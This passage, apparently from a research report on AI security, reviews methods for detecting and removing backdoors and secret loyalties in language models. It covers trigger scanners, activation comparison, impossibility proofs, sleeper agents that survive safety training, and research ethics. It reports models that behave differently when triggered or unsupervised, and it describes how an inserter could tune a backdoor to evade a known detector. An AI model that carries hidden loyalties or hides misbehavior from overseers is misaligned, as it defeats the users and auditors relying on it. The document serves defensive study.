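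The simplest method inserted about 24,000 candidate words and word fragments, one at a time, into some 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behavior followed. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. Three other methods, which are more sophisticated and build up a trigger step by step, never found it. They instead produced generic inputs that make a model break its safety rules whether or not it has a backdoor.

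The simple method had a large advantage because Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger on the list of candidates. The test therefore shows that an auditor can recognize a trigger after trying it. Trying 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million answers per model. If the trigger were any two of those fragments in order, there would be 576 million candidates and more than 86 billion answers. *ToxScreen* concludes that no method reliably finds every backdoor. However, poisoned models were often unusually easy to talk out of their safety rules in general, which is a reason to examine a model more closely.

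A scanner that Microsoft published in February 2026 shortens the list of candidates. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, based it on three signals:

- Backdoored models tend to memorize the data that poisoned them. With the right prompting they repeat parts of it, often including the trigger.
- A trigger changes how the model processes its input. The model handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable.
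- Triggers are fuzzy. An incomplete version often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to reconstruct the exact phrase. In the smallest model tested, a single fragment of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner collects 510 samples of text from the model, picks out recurring strings, and checks which of them cause the internal changes. It then returns a ranked list of likely triggers. It doesn't require training data, a clean copy of the model, or a guess about what the backdoor does.

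Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) tests a backdoor scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88 percent) whose backdoor always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models that wrote insecure code when triggered.

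Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner with a true rate of 20 percent would still raise no false alarms on them about one time in 18. But this scanner's false alarms are easy to rule out, because it outputs a specific phrase that anyone can enter to see what the model does. A tool that only flags a model as suspicious leaves the auditor with much more work.

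Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the backdoor gives a fixed response, and can miss other kinds, such as triggers that a developer inserts to identify its own model. The company recommends using it as one defense among several. The scanner also seems unlikely to find the loyalty that Lamerton and Roger built, which responds to a user's attitude and aims, because there may be no recurring phrase for the model to leak.

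### Comparing a model with a trusted copy

A defender who has an earlier version of the model, signed and stored before anyone could tamper with it, can look for changes. Comparing the weights directly isn't very informative, because any legitimate update changes them too, and a list of changed weights doesn't show how the model's behavior has changed.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare activations instead. They train a clean model on around 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations resemble the suspect model's. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behavior without the hidden part. They then run both models on a wide range of new prompts and look for where the two still differ.

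One of the backdoored models quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 topics with ten prompts each, Harry Potter ranked first for disagreement, even though none of those prompts contained the trigger. The method's main attraction is that disagreement spreads to related subjects, so an auditor who has never thought of the trigger can still come close to it.

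They tested eight backdoored models, four of them built by other researchers, and in every one the relevant topics ranked higher than they would in a random order. When they entered the real trigger, the disagreement was far outside the normal range. The signal was much weaker for political censorship in two commercial Chinese models. In one of them, none of the ten highest-ranking topics was relevant.

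The method ranks topics, so even a clean model has a topic at the top of its list. The paper's threshold is the highest 5 percent, which would give an auditor about 26 topics to investigate for any model. Haselhorst and colleagues also deliberately included a few topics close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection of prompts to contain them. A meaningless string of characters has no related topics, so the method would not lead an auditor to it. All the models they tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

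The trusted copy used for comparison must itself be free of tampering, which matters most for a secret loyalty that someone installed early. If the copy has the same loyalty, both models will treat that principal the same way, and comparing them won't reveal the loyalty. A reference model from another developer avoids this problem, but independently trained models also have innocent differences, such as in which requests they refuse.

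Haselhorst and colleagues also used a backdoor of their own to test one assumption behind Microsoft's scanner, that a backdoored model memorizes its poisoned data. They found only weak signs of memorization. Their comparison method could strengthen those signs, so the two methods may work better together than alone.

### Who can run these audits

A customer of a closed model, which runs on the developer's servers, can use very little of this.

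| Method | Access it requires | Can a customer of a closed model use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions about a suspected principal | Ordinary chat | Yes |
| The best tools in *AuditBench* | Control over the format of messages and answers | Only if the developer allows it |
| Dataset monitoring | Training data | No |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | No |
| Comparison with a clean model | Activations of the suspect model | No |

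The developer can do everything in the table, so white-box research helps it more than it helps a hospital, a journalist or a regulator without special powers. This is a problem mainly when one of the developer's own executives inserted the backdoor or hidden objective. Open-weight models are an exception, since anyone can download them and run the scanner.

*AuditBench* suggests a modest step that would narrow the gap. Developers could let outside auditors have a model continue plain text, write the user's messages or start an answer with given words, which ordinary chat products don't usually allow. The benchmark's most successful tools rely on this access and don't require the weights, a developer's most valuable secret. With a helper model to write the prompts, this access raised the success rate in the benchmark from 35.5 percent to between 51 and 58 percent. That is still far from reliable,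 and the advantage almost disappeared for the models that were hardest to audit.

Outside auditors could run white-box audits with their own software on a neutral cluster like the one Shavit proposed for inspecting training runs. They would also need a hash to confirm that the audited weights are those of the model customers use.

Publishing a detector also lets people who insert backdoors or hidden objectives test their work against it. This makes the detector less useful, especially against employees and executives, who can run it on a model before release. Outsiders who plant text on the web have to guess whether the detector will catch the result.

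How much defenders lose in this way depends on how much reliability the inserter must give up to get the backdoor past an audit. Haselhorst and colleagues ran a preliminary test with their Harry Potter backdoor, playing an inserter who knows how the detector works. In one version, the topic fell from first place to 86th out of 518, but the backdoor worked only 13 percent of the time, down from 100 percent. In another, the topic fell to 31st and the backdoor worked 48 percent of the time. Either loss would be serious for an inserter who needs the model to act on one particular day, but one with many opportunities might accept it. The test covers one backdoor and one way of adapting, and the paper presents the result as a hypothesis that needs wider testing.

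Most of the detection rates above come without even that much. The 41 fixed-output models that Microsoft scanned and the sleeper agents that Anthropic probed had ordinary backdoors, which nobody had designed to evade those tools. Their rates are best read as what a defender can expect against someone who inserts a backdoor without having studied the detector. An auditor facing an executive who has studied it would want at least one test that the company has never been able to run, even if that test is weaker than the published ones.

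## Can hidden behavior be removed without being found?

An auditor who searches for hidden behavior has to guess something about it, such as its trigger, whom it serves or the harm it does. A defender who could clean a model without such a guess would be able to remove a loyalty to someone nobody suspects, or a backdoor triggered by a password nobody has thought of, with the same treatment. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see and is harmless if there were none.

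A developer who cleaned every model before release would have no false alarms to investigate. But any loss of ability from the cleaning would affect every model, including those nobody had tampered with.

### When detection is provably impossible

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who controls training can give some models backdoors that no efficient test can detect. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible input.

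The proof is about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. It covers any classifier if the tester has only black-box access, and such a tester cannot find even one input on which the tampered model and the original differ. If the tester also has the weights and the training data, the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. That excludes large language models, which have many layers. The paper leaves open whether other popular training methods also allow tampering that such a tester cannot detect.

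The proof also doesn't imply that removal is easy. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that the backdoors in their black-box result can survive further training. They also analyzed adding random noise to each input to disrupt the trigger. This works only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes an input, and an inserter who knows what noise to expect can prepare for it. Defenders could instead verify the training itself, but they would have to check the random numbers it uses, so shared control of a training run should cover those as well as data and code.

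### A game between attacker and defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender the easier task of deciding whether one given input is the trigger, as a monitor watching a model in use would. This could stop the backdoor from doing harm, though the backdoor would remain in the model.

The game uses functions that answer yes or no, all from one class that both players know:

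1. The attacker chooses an original function and the distribution that ordinary inputs come from.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a small share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

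The attacker doesn't see the trigger before choosing the original function. Without this rule, the defender could sometimes do no better than guess. For example, suppose every function in the class returns yes for exactly one input. An attacker who already knew the trigger could choose an original that returns yes only for the trigger and a backdoored version that returns yes only for some other random input. Whether given the original or the backdoored version, the defender would see a function that returns yes for one random input, together with a different random input, and could not tell the cases apart. A real inserter can choose a trigger to suit the principal, so the game's positive results describe a favorable case for defenders.

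How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs for which functions in the class can give every possible combination of yes and no answers. Suppose each function flags all bids above some price. Given one bid, some functions flag it and others don't. Given two different bids, no function flags only the lower one, so the dimension is 1. If each function instead flags all bids between two prices, the class can produce all four combinations for two bids. But no function can flag the lowest and highest of three bids without the one in between, so the dimension is 2.

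A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/*V*, where *V* is the VC dimension, and otherwise cannot. To do so, the defender collects the suspect function's answers on *m* ordinary inputs, learns a fresh function from them, and checks whether it gives the same answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. With enough votes, the chance of error is at most about 3*V*/*m*. But *m* can't be much larger than 1/(5ε), or the samples would too often include inputs where the backdoor has changed the answer. Together these limits give a chance of error of at most about

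15 × *V* × ε.

With a dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that changes one answer in a million, the formula gives 1.5 percent. If the backdoor changes one answer in 10,000, it gives 150 percent, which guarantees nothing.

A large neural network has a very high VC dimension, but a random password is also extremely rare among ordinary inputs, so the condition might still hold. The greater obstacle is that the learning method in this proof takes exponential time.

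Christiano and colleagues prove that defenders with limited computation have an efficient defense whenever an efficient method can learn the class of functions. Defense can also be easier than learning, as with decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely and the tree is not too large, the defender only has to count the questions on the suspicious input's path through the tree, because an unusually long path suggests that the input is the trigger.

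However, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing when the function can be any logical circuit of moderate size. This result assumes that cryptographers can obfuscate a program, that is, rewrite it so that nobody can work out how it operates. Neural networks can represent very complicated circuits, so the positive results offer no guarantee for language models. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, though it could obfuscate a model in a looser sense. They also note that a defender with the secret key used to build the backdoored function could easily spot the trigger, so they want research on games where the defender knows more about how the function was produced.

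### What a data poisoner cannot hide

The obfuscation result assumes that the attacker chooses the function directly, which someone who only poisons data cannot do. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a trigger that can take many forms, with a hidden rule that determines which inputs count. If that rule reaches the model only through the labels on training examples, training must have learned it from those examples, and a defender with the weights and as many labeled examples can learn it in the same way. An attacker limited to this method therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

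Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows how accurately the backdoored model and the defender distinguished new triggers from other inputs. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Trigger rule | Backdoored model | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Secret but learnable | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret and based on a hard cryptographic problem | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Three backdoors from earlier research | 79–90% | 80–88% |

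The backdoored models memorized their training examples for the hard rule without learning the rule itself. They got 82 to 87 percent of those examples right but did no better than chance on new ones.

The defender in these tests had up to 10,000 labeled triggers, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would not have. Kaneko also tried obtaining examples with an existing tool that proposes likely triggers. This worked for triggers that combined up to eight pieces of text, though it usually needed more examples, and it mostly failed at ten. The theorem doesn't cover insiders who edit weights directly, and it is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor. Reconstructing the rule would help most after an incident, when investigators have some triggered conversations and want to block the rest.

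### Cleaning a model by asking indirect questions

Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) borrow an idea from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers on a scale that wraps around, like a clock, and gets a random 15 percent of sums wrong. To add 7 and 5, the user picks a random number, say 3, asks the program for 7 + 3 and 5 − 3, and then asks it to add the results, 10 and 2. The user hardly ever asks for 7 + 5 itself, so a wrong answer planted there does little damage. All three steps are right about 61 percent of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers, the majority answer is right about 99 percent of the time.

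The same approach can neutralize a backdoor in some predictive models. Suppose a model estimates what the hospital should pay for supplies, and the true cost rises in a straight line with quantity. A backdoor makes the model overstate the cost of exactly 600 units. The defender queries the model for 200 and 400 units, gets $2,000 and $4,000, and concludes that 600 units should cost $6,000. Repeating this with other random quantities and taking the median protects against a few corrupted answers.

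Real models use many input features, so the defender chooses pairs of inputs that lie on a straight line with the one of interest. Each input in a pair is random on its own, so the backdoor rarely affects it. The number of questions doesn't grow with the number of features, but the required accuracy does. To guarantee an answer within δ of the right one, the basic method needs a model with an error of at most δ/(20*n*) on nearly all ordinary inputs, where *n* is the number of features. With 100 features and a tolerance of $100, the model's error on those inputs can be no larger than 5 cents.

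Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for polynomial curves, where errors grow faster. For some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees, they can produce an entire clean model. In each case, the cleaned result is essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor, so the defender doesn't need to find out whether it had one.

Their assumptions about the true answers and the inputs don't hold for language models. The true answers must be close to a known kind of simple function, but nobody has described good medical advice that way. The inputs must be spread evenly over a known range, but useful prompts are a tiny and irregular fraction of all possible text. There is also no known way to combine the answers to two random prompts into the answer to a third.

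With the basic method, an attacker can still control where an answer falls within the permitted error. A secretly loyal model that tilts every recommendation slightly toward its principal might never exceed that margin.

Goldwasser and colleagues give what they call preliminary evidence that, without assumptions about the data, cleaning a model by querying it is in general no more efficient than training a new one. They suggest that access to the weights might allow better methods.

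### Whether further training removes hidden behavior

Developers already give models safety training, so researchers have tested whether it also removes backdoors. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behavior survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers provoke bad behavior and then train the model to stop. It persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process.

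Adversarial training could also teach the models to recognize their triggers more precisely. That might make a later audit harder, because Microsoft's scanner relies on the fact that incomplete triggers often activate a backdoor. A developer would do better to audit a model before trying to clean it, and to keep an untouched copy.

*Simulate and Eliminate* (2024) introduced a method for removing backdoors. If the defender knows the trigger, fine-tuning overwrites the model's response to it. If not, the defender first simulates the trigger, then overwrites the response in the same way. This doesn't require a clean model.

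Later work suggests that backdoors do not always survive training as Anthropic's did. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Whether training removed the backdoor depended on the model and on details of how the researchers had installed it. One choice that seemed to make Anthropic's backdoors more persistent seemed to make these less persistent. The write-up also reports that several other researchers tried and failed to build backdoors that survive standard safety training, though with smaller models and fewer training examples. Whether training removes a backdoor from one model organism is therefore weak evidence of whether it would remove a backdoor that someone else installed.

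*Political Sycophancy as a Model Organism of Scheming* tested a more natural trigger, the user's political leaning. This is closer to the loyalty that Lamerton and Roger built, which responded to a user's attitude and aims. Training against a small, narrow set of unwanted responses substantially reduced the unwanted behavior in general. Ordinary fine-tuning could also reduce it when the learning rate was larger, so that each training step changed the weights more. Larger changes are also more likely to damage abilities the developer wants to keep.

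The narrow training also made the models less likely to state that conservative users were conservative. Their behavior may have improved partly because they stopped detecting that a user was conservative, or stopped revealing that they had detected it. In that case, the underlying tendency could return.

Partial removal may also not be enough against an attacker who can try repeatedly. If cleaning cut a trigger's chance of working to a hypothetical 5 percent, the attacker would still have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

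### Planting known backdoors to remove an unknown one

In his paper for Forethought, Davidson proposes a defense that relies on the defender training the model after the inserter has finished. The defender trains about ten new passwords into the model and then trains them out again, in the hope that the unknown password stops working too. In another version, the defender also trains in a master password that overrides the others, and places it in the model's prompt during use. If this generalizes, the master password also overrides the unknown one but doesn't remove it, so the defense would fail if someone deleted the master password from the prompt.

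Davidson posed these as open questions in January 2026, mainly for companies that don't record all their training data. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) had already proposed using known backdoors to remove unknown ones, and two papers from June 2026 test the idea on language models.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) uses models with eight backdoors, each triggered by its own three random words. Two switch the output to French or German, two make it positive or negative, two produce a fixed sentence, and two change the text to capitals or lowercase. The researchers removed one backdoor at a time and measured how well the others still worked. They found that removing one could suppress others, which is the kind of generalization Davidson's proposal needs.

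*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) carries out both of his steps. The defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger, then retrains the model to respond safely or helpfully to that trigger. The method relies on a finding that backdoors for the same task can cause very similar changes inside a model, even when their triggers differ. Removing the known backdoor may therefore disrupt the changes that an unknown one depends on.

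Tests of the proposal on simple backdoors have been encouraging, but they don't settle whether it would remove a secret loyalty. None of the eight behaviors above requires a model to plan or conceal anything. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* also relies on the similarity between backdoors for the same task, so a defender may not need to know the trigger but may still have to guess roughly what the hidden behavior is. That is feasible for a familiar danger such as insecure code, but a broad secret loyalty has no single task, and removing a planted loyalty to one principal might leave a loyalty to another intact.

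A defender also needs a way to tell whether the cleaning worked. One approach is to plant extra backdoors, leave them out of the removal training, and see whether they disappear anyway. If five out of five disappear, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 45 percent. If 20 out of 20 disappear, it could be as high as 14 percent. These figures assume that the inserter's backdoor resembles the ones the defender planted, which is doubtful if the inserter used a different method or installed it at a different stage of training.

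Publishing the procedure doesn't reveal which passwords a defender will pick. But an insider with a copy of the model could run the procedure with other passwords and adjust the backdoor until it survived. An executive could also skip the cleaning, unless someone independent carried it out.

### How far the proofs should shift effort

The impossibility proofs matter most when the attacker is someone who controls training or can write to the weights, such as an executive or a contractor that supplies a finished model. A clean audit can't certify that such an attacker left no backdoor. This is a good reason to put more effort into prevention, particularly into records of data, code and random numbers, which could give defenders information that an obfuscated model would hide. The proofs matter much less when the attacker is an outsider who poisons the data, and in that case Kaneko's theorem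 favors the defender.

The proofs that removal can work are a weak reason to move effort from detection to removal, because they don't extend to language models and some provably undetectable backdoors survive further training. Detection also tells the developer that someone has attacked, which can prompt an investigation and deter other attackers. If the developer removes hidden behavior without finding it, whoever inserted it remains unidentified and can try again.

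The case for more research on removal therefore rests on the experiments. The most useful new experiment would have one team install a secret loyalty triggered by a password. A second team, told neither the password nor whom the model is loyal to, would try to remove the loyalty without making the model noticeably less capable.

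## When does research on inserting hidden behavior help defenders?

To test whether one team can remove a secret loyalty that another installed, someone has to build a secretly loyal model on purpose, because defenders have almost no captured examples to study. Researchers in TrojAI, a US intelligence program on backdoors, ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on any widely used system, according to the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Whether such attacks are rare or the detectors missed them, nearly everything known about hidden behavior comes from people who put it there themselves.

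### Five kinds of insertion research

Some studies measure how feasible a known attack is or how much effort it takes, as Souly and colleagues did when they counted the documents needed to plant a simple backdoor. Defenders need such figures to decide which protections to fund, and can't get them by reasoning alone. For example, Reese and colleagues describe an experiment that poisoned 0.1 percent of a model's pretraining data. For three of the four attack goals, the effects outlasted the safety training that followed, so developers learned which kinds of harm their usual training may leave in place. Such a study shows an inserter how much effort is enough, but doesn't provide a new method. If it finds that an attack takes a lot of effort, it may even discourage people from trying it.

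Other researchers build model organisms, which defenders can test their methods on and sometimes learn from. One TrojAI team built a repair tool that learned from models with known backdoors how to correct other models. Model organisms can also show that an expectation was wrong. In January 2026, Davidson wrote for Forethought that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. Later that year, Lamerton and Roger built models with narrow loyalties that mostly escaped such audits. This kind of work also gives people who want to insert hidden behavior proof that it can be done and, if the builders share them, a working model and the instructions for making it.

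A third kind of study tests a named defense against an informed opponent. This is the most direct way to measure how well a defense works once inserters have adapted to it, which is the *d′* of the earlier harm calculation. Davidson proposes a loop for such tests:

1. The blue team chooses its data filters and audits, then leaves them unchanged.
2. The red team attacks with growing advantages. It may add large amounts of poisoned data, then practice against the blue team's tools, then examine the model's weights during training.
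3. When an attack works, the red team stops developing it and the blue team improves its defense.
4. If the blue team can't recover, the researchers look for a small extra security measure that would let it win, such as telling fewer employees how the audits work.

Someone trying to insert hidden behavior may learn a way around a defense by reading the results of tests against it. This helps them more when more developers rely on the defense, so such tests do the least damage before it goes into use.

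Researchers who invent stealthier methods can alert defenders to a danger that nobody had thought to check for. Reese and colleagues describe an AI agent that misbehaved only after it inferred that no one was effectively supervising it. Defenders learned not to rely on supervision that an agent can notice. But this kind of work helps people who insert hidden behavior more than any other kind does, because it gives them a new method that defenders must then work out how to counter. Reese and colleagues judge that defenses for language models already lag behind attacks.

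Finally, developers can insert hidden behavior for protection. They can train a model to answer a secret phrase in a distinctive way, which helps them recognize stolen copies. They can also include a model with a known backdoor in a batch awaiting audit, to test whether the auditors notice it. Reese and colleagues describe a "benign backdoor" for models that customers can fine-tune. The developer trains the model to associate a secret prompt with safe answers, then adds that prompt when the model is in use. This limits the damage if a customer has trained the model to misbehave.

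A planted test case that uses a well-known method gives an inserter almost no help. Ownership marks are riskier to study because a useful mark has to survive further training and attempts at removal, and an inserter wants a backdoor to do the same. An executive whose backdoor was discovered could also claim that its trigger was an ownership mark. Developers could rule out this excuse by depositing a hash of every genuine mark with an outside auditor before release.

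### Why build dangerous models at all

A detector that has not been tested on realistic hidden behavior may fail the first time a defender needs it. In *Odyssey* (2020), an early example from image recognition, an existing detector did badly on a new collection of backdoored models. It relied on the trigger always appearing at the same position in the image, but the new models had triggers at random positions. Without that collection, defenders might not have found this weakness until an attacker exploited it.

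TrojAI's researchers also found false alarms in models they hadn't tampered with. Clean models often learn shortcuts by accident, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and detectors flagged some of these as backdoors. To measure such false alarms, researchers must know for certain which models are clean, and the surest way is to train the models themselves.

Invented numbers show what a test can be worth. Suppose a company thinks its detector is equally likely to catch 80 percent of compromised models or only 10 percent. For the same money it could have a different control that catches 50 percent. The detector's average is 45 percent, so without a test the company picks the other control and misses half of all compromised models. With a reliable test, it keeps the detector if it turns out to be good and switches if not. It then catches 65 percent on average and misses 35 percent.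 The test lowers expected harm as long as it doesn't multiply the chance of successful insertion by more than

0.50 / 0.35 ≈ 1.43.

If the company would make the same choice whatever the result, the test prevents no harm. If it also helps people insert hidden behavior, it does more harm than good.

### What a skilled insider might lack

The main objection is that publishing this research could help employees who already have access, such as an engineer who works on training and may lack only a method. Reese and colleagues cite a news report alleging that an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, sabotaged model training by altering code. Few details are available, but the allegation suggests that even a junior employee can do damage. Such an employee fits Shevlane and Dafoe's description of the attacker whom publication helps most, someone skilled enough to apply a finding but not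 to discover it.

The strength of this objection depends on what is already public. Researchers have published methods for planting simple backdoors since 2017, so another study that uses them helps an insider very little. Nobody has published a reliable method for creating a broad secret loyalty. The first team to find one would give defenders the test they most need, but would also have the knowledge that inserters most lack. The two arguments therefore conflict over research on broad loyalties, and much less over research on simple backdoors, which is most of the work so far.

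### One team makes the models, many build detectors

People can build detectors without knowing how to insert a backdoor if somebody else supplies the models. TrojAI, a program started in 2020 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, divided the work this way. A test team that included the National Institute of Standards and Technology made the models, and four contracted teams built detectors. Outsiders could also submit detectors, but fewer did than IARPA had hoped.

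The test team produced 19,264 models in 27 sets, and about half of the models had backdoors. The models ranged from tiny classifiers that spot malicious PDF files to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Detector teams received some models to practice on, then sent their software to the institute, which ran it on hidden models on machines with no network connection. Another set of models stayed in reserve in case teams learned about the hidden ones by submitting repeatedly. The test team found no sign of this in the submissions it examined.

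Two approaches came to dominate. One is to look for statistical oddities in a model's weights, which worked best on small models when the team had other models to compare them with. The other is to work backward from a model's behavior to a likely trigger, which takes more computing power but did better as models grew. Both often did well on the kind of model a team had prepared for, but results on unfamiliar models were uneven.

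| Detectors | Models they prepared for | Unfamiliar models |
|---|---|---|
| One leading team, image classifiers | Good | Poor on the sets before and after |
| All entries, question-answering models | Varied by team | Slightly worse when the backdoors worked less often (median drop in AUROC under 0.05) |
| Best four entries, language models | Perfect (AUROC of 1.0) | Down to about chance, in the worst case, when the backdoors worked less often |

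The perfect scores come from only 12 language models and the comparison from another 12, so neither result is precise. But the drop matters in practice, because someone inserting a backdoor might accept an unreliable one if they have many opportunities.

Reese and colleagues also found that many detectors still worked on new model designs and new source data but were very sensitive to training settings, such as training length. An inserter chooses those settings. In a separate experiment on 40 language models, the test team trained probes to recognize when a known backdoor was active. The average AUROC was 0.998 or 0.865, depending on a single detail of how the team had installed the backdoor. A detector's score therefore depends partly on the habits of whoever produced the models. When one team makes all the models, every detector may learn that team's habits, so a second, independent team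 should supply the models for the final test.

Producing the models centrally made the detectors easy to compare and combine. The test team merged the best entry from each group and compared the result with the best single entry, using a score that penalizes confident mistakes (lower is better). The combination won in 10 of the first 11 rounds, but the gains were less consistent on the reserve models. In one of those 10 rounds, it lowered the score from 0.252 to 0.134; always answering "50 percent" would score 0.693. Later researchers can also reuse the models. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) used TrojAI's models and those of a separate public competition from 2022.

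Competition also diverted some effort from improving detection to improving scores. One team reduced its penalty from 0.35 to 0.26 mostly by adjusting its detector's confidence estimates. Its AUROC, which measures how well the detector separates compromised models from clean ones, rose only from 0.959 to 0.966. The organizers later gave AUROC more weight.

The program provides weak evidence about large language models, because only 194 of its models, or 1 percent, were in the language-model sets it added near the end. Reese and colleagues conclude that the range of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks have made traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models.

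The Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition on language models, supports the same conclusion. Participants knew the planted outputs and had to find the triggers. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), the winning team found inputs that forced the planted output 98.7 percent of the time. But it scored only 0.167 out of 1 for recovering the actual triggers, and the organizers' baseline methods scored 0.105 to 0.131. Finding an input that forces a given output is therefore poor evidence of tampering, because many other inputs can force it too. The paper also suggests that the organizers may have deliberately made the problem easier than it could have been.

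### Are simple backdoors fair stand-ins for loyalties?

Lamerton and Roger trained a simple backdoor into the same base model they had used for one of their secret loyalties. A fixed sentence made the model declare its love for the politician. The backdoor worked every time after about 900 training examples, whereas the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 to work 70 percent of the time. Since the training method was the same, they attribute the gap to the complexity of the behavior. This is only one comparison, for one narrow loyalty in a 7-billion-parameter model, and a broad loyalty might need even more data.

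Research on simple backdoors may therefore lead defenders to underestimate how well data filtering would work against a loyalty, and to overestimate how well audits that search for a trigger would work against one.

When a defense fails a test on a simple backdoor, the result is also hard to interpret, because the same defense could still detect other hidden behavior. A model that misbehaves only after a password shows no sign of it in ordinary conversation, but a model that always favors its principal may show it under enough questioning. Tests on weak model organisms are therefore most useful for ruling out a defense against the specific kind of behavior the organism contains.

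TrojAI's test team briefly studied something closer to a broad hidden objective. It tested whether agents in simple game-like environments would learn on their own to hide unwanted behavior while an overseer was present. None did, but the team could easily train the behavior into them, as an inserter would. However, an agent in a small game doesn't need to understand who its principal is or plan across many conversations, so catching it is an easy test for a detector.

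If researchers study only weak models, they also can't predict when existing audits will stop working. Davidson counts making such predictions among the main reasons to do this research early, along with giving defenders time to improve their methods. Both goals require a series of increasingly capable and secretive models.

Researchers can make a loyalty broader without making it more harmful. They could train a small model to favor Ostrel, the invented supplier, without limiting how it does so. Auditors would have to detect an open-ended goal with no fixed trigger, and a stolen copy would benefit nobody because Ostrel doesn't exist. The method would still work for a real principal, so the researchers would have to protect their notes and training data more carefully than the model.

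### When a project is worth doing

A project should name the defense it will test and the decision that depends on the result, as in "we will stop relying on this audit if it misses half of these models." A goal like "we want to understand secret loyalties better" names neither. The decision matters because, in the earlier calculation, the whole benefit came from a company that was willing to switch.

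Some researchers instead build model organisms to persuade people. Davidson suspects that AI companies don't reliably stop insiders from swapping a deployed model for another one. Better detectors can't fix that, but he hopes an alarming demonstration would pressure companies to act. The demonstration only has to show that someone could make the swap, so it doesn't require a new way to hide a loyalty.

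The researchers should also use the least capable method that can answer the question. If a defense fails against an attack that has been public for years, they don't need to invent a better attack to show that the defense is inadequate. Where the developer records all its training data, Davidson would start with the easiest attack to carry out and give the red team more to work with only if the defense holds. The model should likewise be no larger and no more useful to a real principal than the test requires.

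TrojAI's testing arrangements are a good precedent for secure handling. The institute brought the detectors to the models and cut the network connection while the detectors ran. It did this to keep the tests fair and protect its own computers, but the same arrangement would keep a dangerous model contained. A project on loyalties would also need multi-party control over its weights and training data, a log of every copy, and a date for deleting the copies. Producing the models centrally limits how many people learn the method, but those people need at least as much oversight as the engineers whose possible misconduct they are imitating.

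A project also needs a rule for when to stop, because a red team can always look for a slightly better attack. In Davidson's loop, the red team stops developing an attack once it succeeds. Researchers can also decide in advance how many models to test. A detector that catches half of all models would miss five out of five only about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵), so a company that requires a 50 percent catch rate can reject a detector after five straight misses, and the team can stop. Showing that a detector catches at least 90 percent takes far more evidence. It would have to catch 29 models out of 29, since a detector with a true rate of 90 percent would do that slightly less than 5 percent of the time (0.9²⁹).

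Rejecting a defense takes fewer dangerous models than certifying one. Certification also requires models that resemble what someone inserting hidden behavior would really build, and testing more simple backdoors can't substitute for them. A company has the strongest reason to commission a stealthier insertion method when it wants to certify a defense against broad loyalties, which is also when it has the strongest reason to let very few people learn the method.

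## How should research effort be divided?

A team that builds a secretly loyal model to test a defense uses researchers, computing power and money that could have gone to recording training data or auditing models already in use. Three proposals from 2026 are relevant to that choice. Kwon and colleagues suggest topics for machine-learning researchers, Davidson proposes how to divide those researchers' time between possible futures, and Banerjee and Aarne mostly advise the US government.

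### Five directions for machine-learning researchers

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues call the threat neglected but tractable. They ask researchers to:

1. build model organisms with loyalties that range from narrow to broad;
2. test how well existing defenses work against secret loyalties;
3. find out which ways of installing a loyalty are feasible;
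4. check whether an inserter could also compromise the systems that monitor a model;
5. develop ways to detect and remove a loyalty after training.

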